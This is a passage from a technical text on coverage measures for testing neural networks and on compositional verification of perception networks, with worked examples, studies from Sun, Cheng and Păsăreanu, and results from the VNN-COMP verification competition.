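MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition independently affects its decision. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) applied this to neural networks in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. The unit is therefore a pair of neurons in adjacent layers, or a pair of groups of neurons. They chose this unit partly because a few training images can be enough to reach full neuron coverage.

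Their basic version, sign-sign coverage, uses the value of each neuron before ReLU and treats zero as positive. Two tests cover the pair (a₁, b) if:

1. a₁ changes sign between the tests.
2. No other neuron in the layer of a₁ changes sign.
3. b changes sign.

Part of their example has three neurons in one layer, and a neuron b in the next:

a₁ = 4x₁ + x₂, a₂ = −2x₂, a₃ = −x₁ + x₂

b = 2·ReLU(a₁) − 7·ReLU(a₂) + ReLU(a₃)

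| Input | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Only a₁ changes sign in the earlier layer, and b changes sign too, so the tests cover the pair. Sun and colleagues describe this as evidence that the condition independently affects the decision. But b is −14 because a₂ rose from 0 to 2, and 2 × −7 is −14. Switching off a₁ alone would have lowered b from 0.8 to 0, which doesn't count as a sign change. In ordinary MC/DC, the other conditions can't cause the change because they keep their truth values, but here they keep only their signs, and their sizes can change enough to decide the result.

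In the other three versions, the condition, the decision or both change in value instead of sign, and the developer decides how large the change must be. For example, value-sign coverage applies when b changes sign although no neuron in the earlier layer does.

Finding suitable tests is fairly practical for small and medium-sized networks. For a fixed activation pattern, a ReLU network is a linear function, so Sun and colleagues can use linear programming to look for a small change that makes an input meet the next condition. For larger networks, they use a gradient-based search. However, the number of neuron pairs grows quickly. Two adjacent layers of 256 neurons each have 65,536 pairs, and for convolutional networks testers usually have to group neurons by channel.

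*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies these measures to the standard test sets of several networks. LeNet-1 recognises digits, ResNet20 classifies small photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line. The table gives coverage as a percentage.

| Measure | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
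|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100 | 100 | 67.7 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
| Multisection coverage, 10 sections | 95.0 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
| Multisection coverage, 1,000 sections | 60.2 | 71.2 | 43.5 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.9 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 5.8 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Value-value coverage | 100 | 99.6 | 46.9 |

A supplier could choose almost any figure from the ResNet20 column. Raising only the threshold, from 0.5 to 0.75, reduces the network's neuron coverage from 99 to 14 per cent. The network also misclassifies almost a third of the test images that give it full neuron coverage. A coverage figure therefore means little without the measure, the threshold and the definition of a neuron, and these have to be fixed before anyone sees the results.

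### The spread of values in a layer

Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023, treats a whole layer as the unit. It measures how widely the neurons' values vary and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, its core is the average size of the entries in the covariance matrix:

NLC = (1 / m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

The covariance of two neurons is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The scores for the layers are then added up, so the result has no natural maximum and can't be reported as a percentage.

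For the sensor network, the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) give hidden values of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is −0.25, so the coverage score is 0.25. A third test, (0.5, 0.5), sets both neurons to zero, which is a new activation pattern. But the variances fall to 0.222 and the covariance moves to −0.111, so the coverage score falls to 0.167.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to this kind of behaviour. They argue that NLC violates two basic principles of coverage, namely that adding tests should never reduce it and that the order of the tests shouldn't matter. A tool could stop the score from falling by ignoring tests that lower it, but the score would then depend on the order of the tests. In the example, it would be 0.25 if (0.5, 0.5) came last and 0.167 if it came first.

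Kim and colleagues also question the experiments that support NLC, because these rely on a ranking of test sets from worse to better that is assumed to be correct. If the ranking is doubtful, agreement with it doesn't show that a measure works. NLC may still usefully describe how varied a test set is, but an assessor can't use it like branch coverage, where a gap is a specific branch that no test has reached.

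### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The early results looked encouraging. DeepXplore starts with an image that several networks classify correctly, and changes it step by step until one network disagrees with the rest. The disagreement reveals a likely error without anybody having to label the new image. To choose each change, it tries to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · out(n, x).

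Here F(x)[c] is a network's confidence in the original class c, j is the network that the search is meant to mislead, and the sum covers the other networks. The last term rewards activating a neuron n that no test has yet activated. Pei and colleagues applied this method to 15 networks and found thousands of errors, including one in which a driving network steered into a guardrail when the image became slightly darker. Retraining with the new images improved accuracy by up to 3 per cent.

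The search looks for both disagreement and coverage, so the number of errors it finds doesn't measure coverage's contribution. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes such successes to the search for adversarial images. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial images occurred throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural images were very sparse there. If faults are everywhere in the space, covering more of it doesn't particularly help find them, and most of the added space may correspond to images that no camera would produce.

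Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or small photographs, then retrained each one three times, with images from three different adversarial methods. One of their measures of robustness was the CLEVER score, an estimate of how much an attacker has to change an image before the network's answer changes. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ:

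τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Neuron coverage and CLEVER were weakly and negatively correlated, with τ between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, if there are no ties, the network with higher coverage is the less robust one in about 65 of every 100 pairs. Coverage correlated positively with robustness only for strong neuron activation coverage on the photographs, and that correlation was weak. Retraining with images that raised coverage didn't reliably improve robustness either.

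These results are weaker evidence against using coverage to choose tests than they appear. Dong and colleagues gave every network on a task the same standard test set, so differences in coverage came from the networks. Their first result shows that a network with high coverage isn't necessarily robust, but not whether a test set with higher coverage finds more faults in a given network. They also found that correlations for GoogLeNet networks often had the opposite sign to those for the other networks.

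In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a term to existing adversarial methods that rewards more varied use of neurons, then examined the resulting test sets. Test sets with higher neuron coverage found fewer defects, contained less natural images and produced predictions more biased towards certain classes. This is worrying for teams that use coverage as a target, because raising coverage made the tests worse.

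*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided methods with gradient-based ones, which change an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended this work on four datasets, and confirmed that coverage-guided methods are less effective than gradient-based ones at finding defects and making networks more robust.

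Defenders of coverage can reasonably reply that almost all these studies treat adversarial images as the faults to find, while a safety engineer may care more about fog or an unusual vehicle than about an attacker who changes pixels. They can also point to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), which reports that structural and non-structural measures complement each other. One non-structural measure, surprise adequacy, compares the neurons' values for a test image with their values during training. An image can be surprising even if it activates no new neuron, so a team could learn something from using both kinds of measure.

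Usman and colleagues looked beyond adversarial images, at the variety of functions the tests exercise and at networks trained on deliberately corrupted data, and still found many of the coverage measures insensitive to defects. They point out that nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron, and that differences in behaviour come from the neurons' values. Their tool therefore records how many tests cover each element. A neuron that only one image in 10,000 activates may deserve attention even though it counts as covered.

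Other researchers blame the choice of unit. *NPC* (2022) argues that nobody knows whether activating one more neuron triggers a new kind of decision, and proposes covering paths of neurons that reflect how the network reaches its decision. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) selects the neurons in a layer that matter most for the output and groups each one's typical values into clusters. The tests then have to cover the combinations of clusters across these neurons. Three neurons with two, three and two clusters give 12 combinations, a manageable target. These units seem more meaningful than single neurons, but a team would have to identify them again after every retraining, and the checks described earlier show how unreliable such identifications can be.

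On balance, the evidence is strong enough to reject neuron coverage as a target for generating tests. Few of the experiments examined using coverage to compare test sets collected for other reasons, so the evidence against that use is weaker. The analogy with code is still influential. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that testers who cover more statements are more likely to find problems in a program, and that coverage for networks should therefore be based on neuron activity.

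### Transformers and language models

Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers, and it isn't clear that the measures make sense for language models. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has a separate value for each token. If a neuron were active for one token in 100, independently of the other tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens would have a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent, of activating it at least once. A single long document could therefore cover almost every such neuron. A tester could instead count each combination of neuron and position, but the figure would then depend heavily on text length.

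Pairs of neurons are a poor fit for language models for a different reason. Sun and colleagues define their conditions for fixed connections between adjacent layers. Transformers, the usual design for language models, rely on attention, which combines information from different positions in the text through connections whose strength depends on that text.

### Covering the situations instead

A team can avoid internal units by measuring coverage of the input space. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl note that structural measures can be burdensome for developers who retrain often, because the measures depend on the network's structure. A list of input situations stays the same when the weights change. Byun and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure for higher assurance.

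Semantic concepts, meaning properties that people can name, are a natural basis for such a list. For a stop-sign detector, engineers might choose four kinds of weather, three levels of light, three ranges of distance, and whether something partly hides the sign. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. If that is too many, the team can require every pair of properties to occur in at least one test, such as fog with darkness or snow with a partly hidden sign. Twelve well-chosen combinations can cover all 53 pairs.

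Twelve images would be a very weak test. Quantitative projection coverage, one of the measures in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), lets engineers require more images for more important combinations. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a detector meets Hawkins's requirement to detect stop signs in 95 per cent of frames for one combination, a team needs 59 independent images with no misses. Doing this for all 72 combinations takes 4,248 images, and more if the detector misses any.

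Testers of ordinary software call a set of inputs an equivalence class if the program should treat them all alike, and they often test only one or two inputs from each class. This method seems well suited to obstacle detection on railways, because the route is fixed and a train has to react to any large object on the track. Engineers could define classes by the object's position (on the track or beside it), its size, its distance and the visibility. One class could be "large object on the track, 200 to 400 metres away, at night".

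The inputs in each class are equivalent under the requirement, but the network may process them differently. For example, it might detect a dark cow in the snow and miss a white one. Inputs to a ReLU network are equivalent in a stricter sense if they share an activation pattern, because the network then applies the same linear formula to all of them. In the sensor network, three inputs with the same pattern are enough to check its formula if they don't lie on a line. The inputs (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5), which should all activate h₁ alone, would have exposed the wrong weight of −3. For a colour image of 128×128 pixels, a tester would need 49,153 inputs per activation pattern, and almost every image may have its own pattern.

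A railway team therefore has to sample many images from each class and estimate an error rate, as for the stop signs. Ordinary recordings won't provide enough images of the rare classes. If one frame in 100,000 shows a person standing on the track in fog, the team needs 100,000 independent frames on average to see this once. The team has to stage or simulate rare situations, and show that the simulated images resemble real ones.

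The main weakness of input-space coverage is that somebody has to list the situations to test. If nobody thinks of wheelchair users, tests can cover every listed combination without including one. Neuron coverage doesn't solve this problem. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) suggests that high neuron coverage might only mean that the tests have the same biases as the training data. A network trained without images of wheelchairs may have no neuron that responds to them, so tests without wheelchairs can still activate every neuron. However, a reviewer can read a list of situations and notice what is missing, which isn't possible with a list of neurons.

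### What an assessor can infer

| Reported result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Full branch coverage of the inference code | The tests have taken every branch of the program | Whether the weights are right; one image may have been enough |
| Full neuron or multisection coverage | No neuron, or no section of a neuron's recorded range, has gone unused | Whether the outputs are right, and whether the tests include situations missing from training |
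| High boundary coverage | Some tests pushed neurons outside the range seen in training | Whether such inputs occur in operation |
| High sign-sign coverage | The tests produced many combined changes of sign in adjacent layers | Whether one neuron caused the change in the other |
| A higher NLC score | The values in the layers vary more widely | Whether any particular behaviour is untested |
| Every listed situation tested | The tests include what the engineers thought of | Error rates, unless each situation has enough images, and situations nobody listed |

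A low coverage figure can be more useful than a high one because an inactive neuron, like an unused line of code, can point to a missing test. To look for that test, a team can search the training data for images that activate the neuron. If most of these show snow-covered signs, the test set probably needs more images like them. If no training image activates the neuron either, it may be doing nothing, and Usman and colleagues suggest that developers could prune it. Pruning would change the network, so they would need to repeat the tests.

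## Verifying parts separately and combining the results

Tests check only the inputs that somebody chose. A verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a property holds for every permitted input. It may instead find a counterexample. On large networks it often runs out of time, so it is attractive to cut the network into parts, verify each one separately and combine the results.

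### The assume-guarantee rule

Engineers combine such proofs by means of contracts. A contract states that a part guarantees a property of its output whenever an assumption about its input holds. For two parts in a row, the assume-guarantee rule runs as follows:

1. The earlier part turns every input that satisfies A into values that satisfy P.
2. The later part turns all values that satisfy P into outputs that satisfy G.
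3. Therefore, the whole network guarantees G whenever its input satisfies A.

P describes the interface. It has to be weak enough that the earlier part always satisfies it, and strong enough to serve as an assumption when verifying the later part.

Suppose the output y of the sensor network must never exceed 1.5 when both readings lie between 0 and 1. The network meets this requirement, because two such readings are never more than 1 apart. Now cut it after the hidden layer and describe the interface by a separate range for each neuron:

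A: 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

P: 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1

G: y ≤ 1.5

The earlier part satisfies its contract. The later part does not, because P allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which would make y equal 2. No pair of readings produces these values, since at most one of the two neurons can be above zero, but the separate ranges don't exclude that combination.

Adding h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 to P makes the proof work. When x₁ is the larger reading, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1, and the same argument works with the readings swapped. The later part then gives y ≤ 1. A cut therefore loses precision unless the interface records how the values depend on one another, and a failed proof is not evidence of a fault until someone has checked whether a real input can produce the values that made it fail.

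In this network, the extra condition is nearly the requirement itself, so the proof for the earlier part must establish almost everything, and the cut saves no effort. Cutting a larger network saves effort only if the later part can be verified using a few simple relations between the neurons at the cut. With 1,000 neurons there, 499,500 pairs have relations that might matter, not counting groups of three or more.

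### Verifying only the last layers

Contracts for camera networks are also hard to specify, because a condition such as "the road bends to the right" cannot be written as a set of limits on pixel values. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) address both this problem and the size of such networks by verifying only the last few layers. Their case study was an Audi network that takes camera images and outputs the next waypoint and direction for a car to follow.

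One of the requirements was that the network never outputs a command to steer far left when the road bends to the right. A small classifier, attached to a layer near the output, represents the condition about the road. It is trained on labelled images to recognise right-hand bends. Like the concept embeddings described earlier, it reads information from the layer without changing the network. The verifier then searches for layer values at which the classifier detects a right-hand bend and the remaining layers output a command to steer far left. If no such values exist, the network meets the requirement, provided the classifier is right.

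The result depends on which layer values the verifier has to consider. Allowing any values is far too cautious. A tool can instead calculate which values the permitted pixels could produce, but the verifier then finds counterexamples such as images without any texture, which experts reject because no camera would record them. Cheng and colleagues therefore record the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training images. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes that they always stay in that range, and a monitor in the car raises a warning when a value falls outside it. The earlier layers need no proof because the monitor checks the values they produce while the car drives.

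The sensor network shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose the two readings never differed by more than 0.4 in the training data. The recorded ranges for h₁ and h₂ are then 0 to 0.4, so y is at most 0.8 and the proof succeeds without using any relation between the neurons. But if one sensor breaks and the readings are 1 and 0, h₁ is 1, which is outside its recorded range. The proof then no longer applies and the monitor would raise its warning, even though engineers built the network for this situation.

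For the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues used training data from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, recorded in varying weather and from different lanes. They proved under these assumptions that the network cannot output a suggestion to steer far left on a right-hand bend. They could not rule out a suggestion to go straight on such a bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause.

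Separate ranges were often too coarse here too, so they sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. This would not help the sensor network, which adds its two values and so needs a limit on their sum at the interface. If h₁ and h₂ are both 1, their difference is 0, which is well within the recorded range. Engineers have to choose relations that match how the later layers use the values, which they may not know for a trained network.

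A cut close to the output leaves few layers to verify, but by that point the network has discarded much of the information in its input. When Cheng and colleagues tried to train a classifier for vehicles in adjacent lanes at such a layer, it did little better than chance, so they could not state requirements about those vehicles there.

### What the proof leaves out

The classifier is the weakest part of this method. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that the road has the property but the classifier outputs "no". The proof doesn't cover these cases, so they claim only a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, and only if the network behaves safely on the training images. Suppose the road bends right in a fifth of all frames and the classifier misses 1% of those frames. Then γ is 0.002, and at 30 frames a second, the proof doesn't cover about one frame every 17 seconds.

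These are also likely to be the frames that matter. If the earlier layers encode a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, the values at the cut will look like those of an ordinary left-hand bend and lie within the recorded ranges, so the monitor raises no warning. The classifier outputs "no", so the proof doesn't apply, and the car may steer left. The proof establishes that the last layers act consistently on what the earlier layers pass on, but testing is still needed to check whether the earlier layers represented the road correctly.

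Better monitors can narrow the gap somewhat. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that stores which neurons were active together during training. It works on networks of any size, as long as the monitored neurons use ReLU, and any pattern it reports as unseen did not occur in training. It can miss unseen patterns, however, because the stored set also includes some that never occurred. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, stress that rigorous monitor design also depends on data from outside the intended operating conditions, which teams usually have little of.

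### Contracts around the whole network

The values at a network's output already have a meaning, so a contract is easier to write there than at a hidden layer. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) illustrates this with a car that must stop within three seconds of a red light. A network labels the camera image, and a conventional braking system acts on the label.

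The contract for the braking system and the vehicle says that whenever the label is red, the speed reaches zero within three seconds. Engineers can prove this with a model checker, a tool that explores every state a model can reach. The contract for the network covers regions of the input space, each with a centre c and a radius r:

|x − c| < r ⇒ label(x) = label(c)

An algorithm groups training images that lie close together and share a label, and a verifier checks whether the network gives that label to every image in the region around each group. If that requirement is too strict, the contract can forbid only dangerous mistakes. For example, it might allow the network to sometimes label a green light as yellow, but not to confuse green with red.

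The braking example has no experimental results, and its second contract would be hard to use. A colour image of 1,000 × 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and a photograph of a red light at a new junction will probably lie outside every region around the training images, where the contract guarantees nothing. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose guards that detect such inputs and make the system take a safe action, but a car that did this at every unfamiliar junction would be impractical.

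### Calculating what the network has to guarantee

In a later paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues leave the network out and calculate what the rest of the system needs from it. Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it, and a controller steers accordingly. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

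The method needs a model of the controller and the aircraft with a finite number of states. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is left of the line, near it or right of it, and points left, straight ahead or right, which gives nine combinations. The calculation then goes through these steps:

1. Mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
2. Allow the network to report any of the nine combinations at any time, however wrong.
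3. Work backwards from the marked states, and also mark every state from which the system can reach one without waiting for another report from the network.
4. Merge the histories that look the same at the interface, and forbid a report if it could lead to a marked state in any of them.
5. Keep all the sequences of reports that remain.

The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety. Every network that satisfies it keeps the modelled aircraft safe, and a network that violates it can lead to an error. This assumption is often much weaker than requiring correct estimates. For example, if the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right, the network may report any of three of the nine possible combinations, because the controller turns left in response to all three. A tester with an image of this situation can therefore accept those three answers and fail the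 network only for the other six, which can lead to an error.

Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the calculation with finer divisions of the distance, on a laptop:

| Possible reports | States in the model of controller and aircraft | States in the assumption | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 |

The assumptions stay small, but the time rises steeply for the finest division. The number of layers in TaxiNet does not affect any of these figures, because the calculation does not use the network's internal structure.

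The rule still needs a proof that the network and its camera satisfy the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible. They propose either testing the network against requirements such as the one with three permitted answers, or using a monitor that follows the network's reports during taxiing and aborts when a sequence violates the assumption. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it needs a stricter assumption that is safe for every position compatible with the reports.

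To find out how often the monitor would intervene, they measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images. In their published error model, the network recognised an aircraft to the right of the line in only 60 per cent of cases and otherwise classified it as near the line. With the monitor, the modelled aircraft never left the taxiway, but the probability of an abort approached 1 as the journey grew longer. It rose more slowly with a more accurate version of the network. The guarantee also ends at the abort, so the safety case needs a separate argument that stopping there is safe.

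Both case studies prove a contract for the part that is easier to analyse and rely on a monitor for the difficult part, so neither is a complete proof of the system. The proofs are still valuable because they rule out whole classes of error in the controller or the last layers.

### Dividing by input region

Engineers can also divide a task by splitting its inputs into regions. If the regions together cover every permitted input, and the output meets the requirement in each region, it meets the requirement for every permitted input. In the sensor network, the regions could be x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂. The output y is x₁ − x₂ in the first region and x₂ − x₁ in the second, and neither can exceed 1. This division loses no precision because no proof has to discard the dependencies between the hidden values.

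ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes the idea furthest. It outputs one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The output depends on seven quantities, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. For two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, the developers fixed a set of values and trained a separate network for each combination. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe 45 resulting networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons.

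These networks make unusually good software units. Each has a requirement and an interface in physical quantities, and engineers can run it alone. Each also remains the same unit after retraining, because engineers define it by the situation it handles rather than by what its neurons do. Parts made by cutting up a trained network lack this advantage.

They are also small enough to verify. Păsăreanu and colleagues report proofs for 177 regions around known inputs. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives specific kinds of wrong advice. One contract guarantees "clear of conflict" for every input whose five values, scaled to a common range, differ from a given centre by no more than 0.28 in total, so if all five change equally, each can change by up to 0.056. The analysis also found inputs for which a network advised a strong right turn although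 there was no conflict, and the system's developers confirmed such errors.

Proofs about single networks don't cover the selection between them. As the time to the loss of vertical separation runs down, the system switches from one network to the next, and two networks that each meet their requirements could still advise opposite turns just before and after the switch. Verification tools have had trouble with such switches. One benchmark in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers, was originally a tree of small networks in which one network chooses the next. Its proposers replaced the tree with a single larger network for this reason.

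The approach also depends on having few inputs. Splitting the range of each of five inputs in half gives 32 regions, but doing the same for every value in a 128×128 colour image gives 2⁴⁹¹⁵² regions, and no useful subset of them corresponds to "snow on the sign".

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Most leading verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation calculates limits layer by layer. Its simplest form keeps a separate range for each neuron and, for the sensor network, gets y ≤ 2, as the crude contract did. Better versions keep linear relations between the values. When the limits are still too loose, branch and bound splits the problem into cases, such as h₁ above zero and h₁ at zero, and calculates tighter limits for each. Two cases are enough for the sensor network, but a network with 300 ReLU neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰.

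In 2025, the competition compared seven tools on 25 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists networks ranging from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range. In 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

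The 94 per cent success rate is weak evidence about performance on large networks. Nearly a third of the problems came from a sentence-classification benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. The image classifier VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, contributed 18 problems, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Effective inputs |
|---|---|---|
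| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,000 |

Parameter counts alone can be a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the number of inputs that vary also matters. In the benchmark with the image generator, one network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a specified distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs. This avoids describing images by their pixels, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce.

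Accurate networks with larger images are harder to verify. For another 2026 benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify. In each of the 60,000 tasks, the tool had 1,000 seconds to decide whether any small change to the pixels could alter the classification. It timed out on 5 per cent of all tasks and on 14 per cent of those for the most accurate network. That network classified 85 per cent of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove the correct classification robust for only 60 per cent, against changes of at most 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

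Such a proof also falls far short of showing that a system meets a requirement to detect stop signs. It shows only that the network gives one particular photograph the same label when its pixels change very slightly. A competition benchmark based on the YOLO detector is closer to the stop-sign task, but it replaces YOLO's backbone with a much smaller network and uses images of 52×52 pixels.

These sizes explain why engineers might want to verify parts separately. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, draws on research that includes a recent paper by Duong, Shriver and colleagues on verifying networks compositionally with assume-guarantee reasoning. The competition supplies complete networks and scores only the final answers, so it doesn't measure how much verifying the parts separately helps.

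Verifiers also make mistakes. In 2026, the organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. A false claim of proof is particularly hard to detect because usually nobody knows the right answer, and the error is found only if another tool produces a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore include problems with known answers. Ladner and colleagues give a longer-term goal of having tools output proofs that a separate program can check. For a safety case, such proofs would be more valuable than the ability to verify even larger networks.

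### What to verify again after retraining

A contract separates evidence about the two sides of an interface, so a change on one side need not invalidate all the evidence about the other. How much work this saves depends on where the interface is.

| Change | Verify again | Evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Layers after the cut, with the earlier layers frozen | The later layers, against the old interface | Recorded ranges and relations; the classifier that recognises bends |
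| Layers before the cut | Whether their values still satisfy the interface; the classifier | Proof that the later layers turn P into G |
| The whole network | All proofs and tests of the network | Proof of the controller; the assumption derived from it |
| One network in a family like ACAS Xu | That network; the switches to and from its neighbours | Proofs of the other networks |
| The controller | The controller, and the network's reports against the new assumption | Recorded outputs of the network on the test images |

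The method of Cheng and colleagues works well with a frozen backbone. If the cut lies at the end of the backbone, retraining the head leaves the recorded ranges and the bend classifier unchanged, so the team only has to run the verifier on the new head. But if the team adds training images, for example of snow, the recorded ranges may widen even though the backbone has not changed. The old proof covers only the narrower ranges, so the team has to repeat it or accept more warnings from the monitor.

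Retraining the backbone is more likely to invalidate existing proofs. The proof for the later part of the sensor network holds for any values with h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, whichever neurons produce them, so it would still hold if training only shrank the weights into h₁ and h₂. But if training produced the version with g₁ and g₂, the readings 1 and 0 would give g₁ + g₂ = 2 and violate the contract. The new network needs a different interface, g₁ + 2g₂ ≤ 2, and new proofs on both sides, although it computes the same function. The instability of trained parts described earlier therefore affects proofs as much as tests. Contracts at the network's output avoid the problem because "distance from the centre line" means the same in every version.

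Separate verification saves the most repeated work when the system is a family of networks. The 2026 competition checks four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and six more properties on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. A team that retrained a network checked only on the four shared properties would have to repeat just those four problems. At the competition's limit of 116 seconds per problem, this would take less than eight minutes, compared with six hours for the complete set.

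Sometimes an old proof can cover a retrained network without running the verifier again. The sensor network's output is at most 1 and the limit is 1.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5. Suppose retraining changes each of the four weights into the hidden layer by at most δ and leaves everything else unchanged. With readings between 0 and 1, each hidden neuron changes by at most 2δ and the output by at most 4δ. The output therefore stays within the limit if δ is at most 0.125. Such estimates grow quickly with depth. If every layer can double a difference, 20 layers can multiply it by about a million.

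A team could instead use a verifier to find the largest difference between the old and the new network. The 2026 version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, allows a specification to refer to several networks, so engineers can now state this problem in a standard form. Solving it may be as hard as verifying the new network from the beginning.

Converting the network for the vehicle's computer can also invalidate a proof, because verifiers typically model the network with exact numbers, while the deployed program rounds them. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues had to specify the software version and set a tolerance of 0.0001 because small rounding differences could change whether a borderline counterexample counted as valid.

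### Integration tests that remain

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, argues that a proof about a model has practical value only once engineers have connected it to the system's requirements. It proposes that interfaces specify units, coordinate systems, how long a value is valid and how to treat unknown objects, and that teams version each contract along with the model. The paper doesn't test these proposals experimentally, but they point to errors that separate proofs can miss. For example, if a network outputs an angle in degrees and the controller expects radians, both may satisfy their contracts and the aircraft will still turn by the wrong amount, an error that testing the connected software reveals immediately.

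Testers also have to check the models behind the proofs. The TaxiNet proof models an aircraft as moving between a few positions in fixed steps, but a real aircraft has momentum and may skid on a wet surface. The team can compare recorded movements with the model. If the model doesn't allow one of them, the team has reason to change the model and recalculate the assumption.

Monitors need to be tested separately. Testers need to feed the system values outside the recorded ranges and measure the time from the warning to a safe state, including at the highest permitted speed. They also need long, ordinary drives to measure how often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. For a family of networks, testers should run encounters that cross from one region to the next and check whether the advice reverses at the boundary.
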